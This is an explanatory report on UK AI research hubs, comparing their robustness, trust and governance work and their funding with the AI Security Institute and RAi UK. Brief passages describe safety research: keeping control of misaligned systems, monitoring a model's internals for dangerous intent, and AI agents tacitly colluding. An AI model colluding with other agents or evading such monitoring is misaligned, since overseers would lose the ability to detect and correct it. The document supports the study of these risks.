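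The changes that looked worst to a person often did less harm than milder-looking ones. On MMBench, a test of how well models understand pictures, severe darkening lowered the nine main models' scores by 1.6 percentage points on average, while a mild blur that resembles the view through textured glass lowered them by 8.1. Flipping a picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 kinds of severe damage. The largest losses came from warping images or resampling them to a larger size, which is worrying because software often resizes a photograph before a model receives it.

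In the worst case, one model's accuracy fell by 34 points, from 88% to about 54%. The same model scored 40% with no image at all, so the damage removed about 70% of the benefit of having the image. Larger models were not always more robust. In the Qwen family, the eight-billion-parameter version lost 30 points in its worst case and the four-billion-parameter version lost 26.

So a hospital or carmaker cannot tell just by looking at an image whether a model will handle it well. The results may not hold for the strongest commercial systems, since all 11 models tested have publicly available weights and at most about 30 billion parameters. The losses were also much smaller on a second test that depended more on reasoning and less on the picture.

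Other researchers at the hub are working on how to test models. Gen AI Hub's *Hub researchers use concept-based attack to stress test AI safety* describes a method for checking whether image classifiers still recognise a subject when a generative model draws it in a new pose or setting. Miguel Rodrigues of University College London (UCL) wants to make evaluation cheaper by combining a few human judgements with many from an AI judge, according to Gen AI Hub's *Live projects board*. Suppose an AI judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 of them, it also passes 90%, but human markers pass only 80%. In the simplest version of the method, researchers would subtract the ten-point difference and estimate that about 80% of all the answers are right, with a margin of error that depends mainly on the 200 answers marked by humans.

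The project on the board closest to frontier AI safety research is led by Pasquale Minervini, Fazl Barez and Yihong Chen. They plan to automate the study of a model's internal workings. A second model would then use those internal signals to detect dangerous intent before it appeared in the first model's text. The team is still looking for collaborators with access to frontier or other widely used models, so the safeguard is not yet tested.

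The Gen AI Hub has published a selection of 59 papers from 2024 onwards. Judging by their titles, about a dozen concern robustness, security, fairness, explanation or the effects of AI on society. They include studies of deepfake sounds and of whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. Most of the others are about improving methods or applying them to subjects such as molecules, cells, floor plans and music. For example, the hub says DiffRatio produces better images in a single step and cuts the memory needed for training by up to 50%.

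The count of titles suggests that trust is a substantial minority interest for this hub, although its statement of purpose makes trust sound like half of the mission or more. The count is a rough measure, and some of the methods papers could indirectly make models more reliable.

The hub has included social scientists from the beginning. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at UCL, was on the team that wrote the 2023 outline. He and Rodrigues now lead one of the seven working groups listed in Gen AI Hub's *Get involved in the hub*. The group's subjects include the rights of people whose data trains a model and who is responsible when it malfunctions. Stilgoe and Canhui Liu, also of UCL, are studying where AI research is heading and how far the values behind it differ from those of the public. They hope to inform government funding and regulation.

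For this study, Stilgoe and Liu are looking for existing data on research portfolios, patents and publications. These can show which problems researchers choose, but finding out what the public wants will require other evidence. Neither appears on any of the board's technical projects, which suggests that the hub mostly runs its social research separately from its engineering. In at least one exception, Liu is the hub's listed author on a survey of security in robots that use vision-language models.

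In 2026 the hub awarded £400,000 to four university-led dataset projects, chosen from almost 100 applications. Gen AI Hub's *Universities awarded £400,000 to build datasets shaping the future of AI* presents them as a way to make AI safer and more reliable, which fits two of them. Northumbria University will test language models on satellite operations, where operators make more than 144,000 emergency manoeuvres a year to avoid collisions and need to know when a model's output is uncertain. The University of Sheffield will work with the fact-checking charity Full Fact to test how well models check evidence in long documents. The other two datasets, from Queen Mary University of London and UCL, record everyday sounds and performers' movements. They may lead to better models, but they are mainly about perception and creative work.

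### AI4CI: privacy and trust in a pandemic

AI4CI gives social questions a larger formal place in its programme. It studies systems in which many people and devices share information and act on it. *Artificial Intelligence for Collective Intelligence* (Bullock, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research strategy with five areas of application: cities, pandemics, the environment, finance and healthcare. Two further themes, human-centred design and "infrastructure and governance", apply to all five. Societal impact is therefore a core question in the hub's plans, as is privacy, which its researchers want to develop new methods to protect.

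A pandemic shows why these subjects are hard to separate. If a country carries out 10,000 tests a day and 10% are positive, it counts 1,000 cases. If a laboratory that handles a fifth of those tests then wrongly reports them all as negative, the count falls to 800 and the epidemic seems to be shrinking. Bullock and colleagues report that unreliable laboratories distorted estimates of how fast Covid-19 was spreading in the UK, and that ministers made less well-informed decisions as a result. They want AI to detect and correct such errors automatically.

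A system could look for the faulty laboratory by comparing each laboratory's results with those of others that serve similar people. That requires information about who took the tests and where they live, which patients may not want to share. The hub's strategy for healthcare includes federated learning and other ways to learn from records without revealing whose they are. These methods could help with pandemic data too, but the more detail they hide, the harder it may be to tell whether a laboratory is faulty or local infections have really fallen.

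Advice to one person affects others, which creates an ethical problem. An app designed only around its user's interests might tell a healthy young adult not to worry about an infection, even if that person was about to visit an elderly relative. Bullock and colleagues argue that AI agents should take these effects into account and explain them to users. They also warn that machine learning tends to capture what is typical, but the people who differ most from the average are often those who most need help.

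The hub's work on human-centred design includes experiments on what makes people trust a system, how they lose that trust and how to restore it, because good advice only helps if people follow it. Users and other affected groups are to help design the prototypes, which is the strategy's main form of public involvement. One proposal is to show people personal risk scenarios so that more of them follow public-health guidance. This comes close to manipulation, and Bullock and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that earlier attempts to "nudge" the public were criticised for disempowering or even coercing people. Increasing trust can also do harm, for example if an app persuades people to believe a wrong forecast.

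On governance, the hub wants to settle who may use the data, who is accountable for decisions, and how countries should cooperate when a disease crosses borders. Bullock and colleagues recommend building ethical and legal checks into each project's data management plan. For guidance, they would draw on the European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI and the work of AISI, the government's safety institute. The strategy includes no method for deciding what to do when these checks conflict with the need to act quickly.

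The ethical problem takes another form in finance. The hub hopes to give regulators early warnings of crashes and to protect amateur investors from following the herd. But if thousands of investors acted on the same warning, they could cause the crash it predicted, as in INFORMED-AI's trading example. Bullock and colleagues suggest testing financial models in the regulator's "sandbox", a controlled environment for new products, though a sandbox may not reproduce how a real market reacts.

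The hub's published results are harder to find than its plans. The University of Bath's list for *AI for Collective Intelligence (AI4CI)* includes a November 2026 paper by Palacios and colleagues on forecasting bed occupancy in hospitals under pressure. This is a useful application for managers, but the paper's title does not suggest research on privacy, ethics or governance. Bath's list covers only part of the hub's work, and researchers at the other universities may have done more on these subjects.

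### Electronics and chemistry

APRIL develops AI tools for finding new semiconductor materials and designing microchips. It aims to make electronics that are faster, cheaper and greener and that use less power, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh secures £24 million boost for AI innovation*. At the launch of the Generative Models hub, Santhosh Sivasubramani of APRIL presented a roadmap for using generative AI to develop alternatives to today's standard chip technology, according to Gen AI Hub's *Gen AI research poster exhibition*.

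Reliability matters a great deal in chip design because manufacturers cannot easily repair a flaw in a finished chip. APRIL's engineers will need to check what their tools produce, as chip designers already do. But the university did not present the reliability of AI as one of APRIL's research questions. In the same announcement, it described improving the safety of AI in healthcare as a crucial aim of CHAI, its other hub.

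AIchemy combines AI, robotics and chemistry. In UKRI's published outline, the team planned six initial research projects, a common format for sharing chemical data and code, and training to bring more AI researchers into chemistry. They had 26 industrial partners and access to automated laboratories in Liverpool and London.

Safety could be a research question here in at least two ways. A robot that chooses and runs its own experiments might combine chemicals that react dangerously, so researchers could study how it should detect when a prediction is too uncertain to act on. Software that predicts which molecules are toxic helps chemists avoid them, but other people might misuse it to find them. The government's response to the AI regulation consultation identified the misuse of chemical discovery tools as a risk of AI.

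AIchemy's outline mentions neither safe automation nor misuse, though laboratory safety rules and EPSRC's responsible innovation requirement still apply to it. Judging by their founding documents, safety is only a general duty for both AIchemy and APRIL. Those documents date from 2023 and 2024, so either hub may have started safety projects since.

The question of misuse applies to the Generative Models hub as well as AIchemy. The hub has a working group on molecular design, and its list of papers includes two on generating molecules. The working group's published description covers medicines and materials but does not mention misuse.

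## How the hubs compare with bodies set up for AI safety and responsible AI

AISI exists to study the risks of the most capable models, and the misuse of AI is one of its main subjects. RAi UK exists to promote responsible AI. The hubs have a broader purpose, so comparing them with these two bodies helps show which parts of safety research the hubs cover.

### AISI and the most capable models

The government set up AISI in November 2023 and had put £100 million into it by the time it announced the hubs, according to its press release that day. AISI is a research organisation within DSIT, not a regulator. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He presented this at the Munich Security Conference as a turn towards national security and crime, according to the defence-industry trade body ADS (*UK AI Security Institute established*, 2025).

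By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October the Chancellor promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not give the period the money covers.

AISI's researchers test leading models before and after companies release them. They ask how much a model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and how far it could sway people's opinions. They also study how to make a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend (alignment), and how to keep control of a system that is not fully aligned. AISI gives seven examples of its research areas, none of which is about bias or fairness.

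The AI Security Institute (AISI) recently compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. It found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as capable on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If a closed model turns out to be dangerously good at hacking, governments may therefore have only about half a year before criminals can download a similar one. A well-equipped university team could repeat this comparison because companies had already released all the models, but unlike AISI, it could not test a model before its release.

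The AI Security Institute (AISI) also funds research elsewhere. Its first scheme, the systemic safety grants, supported 20 projects on the risks of using AI in settings such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers between £50,000 and £200,000 for work on problems such as misuse and attempts to bypass safeguards.

The largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) runs with money from governments, companies and charities. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The £27 million available gives an average grant of about £450,000. AISI expected to open another round in the summer, but now tells applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

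Some of this research uses the same kind of mathematics as the hubs. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Developers cannot easily predict which parameter settings an ordinary optimiser will find. Silverstein and Ganguli are testing one whose results should follow a known probability distribution, hoping to steer training away from misaligned solutions. ProbAI's researchers also work with distributions over parameter settings, but mainly to measure how uncertain a model's answers are.

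### RAi UK and responsible use

RAi UK focuses on how organisations develop and use AI, whether or not the system is a frontier model. Ministers announced its £31 million award in June 2023, in the UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*. Sarvapali Ramchurn, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, leads RAi UK. According to the university, the programme funds research, trains people who build or use AI, and advises the public and policymakers. It aims to produce guidelines, case studies and policies as well as technology.

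The team has produced a toolkit of prompts, case studies, cards and videos to help researchers think through the effects of their work. In January 2026 RAi UK (2026) also announced funding for 11 collaboration projects involving universities, NHS trusts, charities and companies, in fields including healthcare, education, justice and online safety. The projects share close to £200,000, or about £18,000 each, which is enough for a pilot study but not for a long research programme. Southampton's list of outputs from 2024 to 2026 includes four conference papers, a journal article and a report, but omits work that RAi UK funded elsewhere.

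The Arts and Humanities Research Council, another part of UKRI, runs a smaller programme called Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID). On the day the hubs were announced, BRAID received £2 million for projects on what responsible AI means in areas such as education, policing and the creative industries.

### Access, money and independence

| | AISI | RAi UK | The nine hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems studied | Frontier models | AI in use across society | Mathematical methods, medical and edge AI, generative models, AI for science |
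| Main harms in view | Cyber-attacks, other misuse, loss of control | Unfair or harmful effects on people and communities | Wrong or overconfident answers, corrupted data, loss of privacy |
| Methods | Model testing, research on safeguards and alignment | Studies across several disciplines, guidance, training | Proofs, algorithms, experiments, some social research |
| Unreleased frontier models | Access through agreements with companies | No known access | No known access |
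| Funding | £66 million a year | £31 million in total | £80 million over five years |
| Position | Inside a government department | Led by a university | Led by universities |
| Intended users | Governments and AI companies | Policymakers, regulators, organisations that use AI | Researchers, industry, hospitals and other public bodies |

The hubs' £80 million comes to £16 million a year, or about £1.8 million per hub. AISI's annual budget is about four times what all nine hubs receive together, and only part of the hubs' money goes to reliability or security. The ratio slightly overstates the difference in activity, because universities pay a fifth of the hubs' costs. The June 2023 announcement gave no period for RAi UK's £31 million, so its annual funding cannot be compared in the same way.

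Being inside government brings AISI close to decision-makers. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She then became AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In November 2026, AISI's directors wrote directly to the Prime Minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). No hub director has a comparable position, but academics at a hub can criticise government policy more freely than officials can.

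AISI also depends on the companies whose models it tests. It gets early access by working closely with them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also support the Alignment Project, with OpenAI giving £5.6 million. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited AISI with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China on powerful AI agents, but described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The hubs have industrial partners too, but most of their research does not require a company's permission to examine its newest product.

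### Shared people and funders

EPSRC was also AISI's partner in the systemic safety grants, along with Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that supports businesses. The scheme began with £4 million and was due to grow to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

At least one hub director won a grant. The AI Security Institute lists Themis Prodromakis, who leads APRIL, and Alexander Serb, also of the University of Edinburgh, as leaders of a project called "Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies". Judging by its title, the project has little to do with APRIL's work on electronics, so the grant is better evidence that hub researchers can move into safety work than that APRIL has done so.

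The scheme's topics also included how competition or collusion might emerge among AI agents without anyone designing it. Michael Wooldridge's bid for a foundations hub included a similar question, how to stop AI systems from tacitly colluding. EPSRC turned down that bid but later helped to support research on the problem through AISI, on a far smaller scale of £200,000 or less per project.

RAi UK has a more direct connection with the hubs. Ramchurn was on the team that bid for National Edge AI. Southampton also lists the UKRI AI research hubs among the many programmes that RAi UK planned to work with as a coordinator of British AI research. EPSRC expects the hubs to collaborate with other groups working on similar problems, according to UKRI's *Artificial intelligence and robotics theme*. But neither the plan nor the expectation mentions a particular joint project, and Ramchurn's membership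 of both teams does not prove that they share research.

There is less evidence on whether UKRI kept its February 2024 promise to improve links between regulators and the researchers it funds. RAi UK planned to work with regulators, but it won its award eight months before the promise. UKRI's account of its AI and robotics programmes, updated in November 2026, describes the hubs, RAi UK and several other investments but does not mention regulators. UKRI may have arranged meetings or secondments that it did not publicise, but the public evidence does not show that it kept the promise.

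### How UKRI divided the work in 2026

UKRI published an AI strategy in February 2026 and linked two large competitions to it, one for research on explainability and one for fundamental research on new kinds of AI.

The explainability competition offers up to £10 million over two years for projects starting in February 2027. Grants are capped at £482,000, so the full budget would fund about 20 projects at the maximum. UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* invites work on uncertainty quantification and counterfactual explanations, which ProbAI and CHAI already study. It also invites work on mechanistic interpretability (how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour) and on the steps a model takes to reach a conclusion. Safety researchers use both kinds of research to study frontier models.

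UKRI wants this research partly for safety and partly because it thinks a lack of trust is slowing AI adoption. It will not fund projects that are mostly social science, law, policy or ethics, but it will assess "ethics and responsible research and innovation" as one of five separate criteria. Reviewers of the hub bids instead considered these matters as part of research quality.

For the other competition, UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, EPSRC planned to fund a single laboratory with up to £40 million over six years. In June it chose two, at Oxford and UCL, with £60 million between them (Saran, 2026, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*). Each university already leads a hub. EPSRC told applicants to avoid duplicating the main interests of the frontier AI companies but otherwise left the subject open. A laboratory could therefore decide to develop systems that are safer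 by design, but EPSRC did not ask for this.

The conditions on responsible innovation were almost the same as for the hubs, and EPSRC again listed no paid post for it. EPSRC also wanted the laboratory's advisory board to include people from industry, academia and DSIT, but did not mention regulators.

UKRI divides its staff's responsibilities in a similar way. One manager is responsible for the hubs, another for responsible and trustworthy AI, including RAi UK, and a third for fundamental AI. This is a practical way to run a large portfolio, but it keeps the separation UKRI made in 2022 between general AI research and the study of responsible AI, although UKRI describes responsible AI as a theme across all its AI funding.

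### Is this a sensible division of labour?

One criticism is that too little public research money goes to the risks of frontier AI. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that the project's initial £15 million "doesn't seem huge" and was presumably less than one philanthropic funder spent on AI safety in a year. The post does not mention the hubs, but their record could support the broader criticism. Few of their projects concern frontier models, and the Generative Models team that hopes to detect dangerous intent inside a model is still looking for collaborators with access to a frontier model.

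This criticism applies better to UKRI than to the government as a whole. AISI spends more in 15 months than the hubs will receive from EPSRC in five years. UKRI also helps to fund the Alignment Project, although AISI has not published how much UKRI contributes. The criticism would be more precise if it were limited to research outside AISI, where a British academic who wants long-term public funding for work on frontier safety has fewer options than one who wants to apply AI to chemistry. The £27 million for alignment came partly from companies and charities and supports researchers around the world. No similar round is likely this year.

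The opposing view is that general reliability research and specialised safety work each do things that the other cannot. AISI has accepted part of this argument. When it launched its systemic grants in 2024, it explained in *Systemic AI safety fast grants* that it had so far concentrated on the models themselves, but that the risks also depend on "the systems and infrastructure in which they operate". Several hubs study such systems, and their work may help answer AISI's concern, though this is an inference. For example, AISI can find out whether a new model would help a criminal attack a hospital's computers, but it is not set up to find out whether a model that recommends treatments has mistaken a correlation for a cause, which is what CHAI studies.

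The hubs' methods could also improve AISI's tests. A model that fails all 50 of its attempts at a dangerous task might be incapable of it, or might have a 5% success rate and have failed by chance. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 5% success rate will fail all 50 in about one test in 13. An attacker who let the same model try 100 times would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success. Statisticians like those at ProbAI could help AISI decide how many attempts are enough and how confident to be in the result.

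Some people in AI safety are interested in mathematical work of this sort. At the launch of the Alignment Project in July 2025, one backer quoted by the UK government hoped for "mathematically rigorous understanding and assurances for advanced AI systems", which is close to what Erlangen's researchers want. According to the forum post, the project's research agenda was "surprisingly theoretical" and included information theory, INFORMED-AI's main tool. Researchers at the hubs therefore have relevant skills, but they would need access to suitable models and money to adapt their methods before AISI could use the results.
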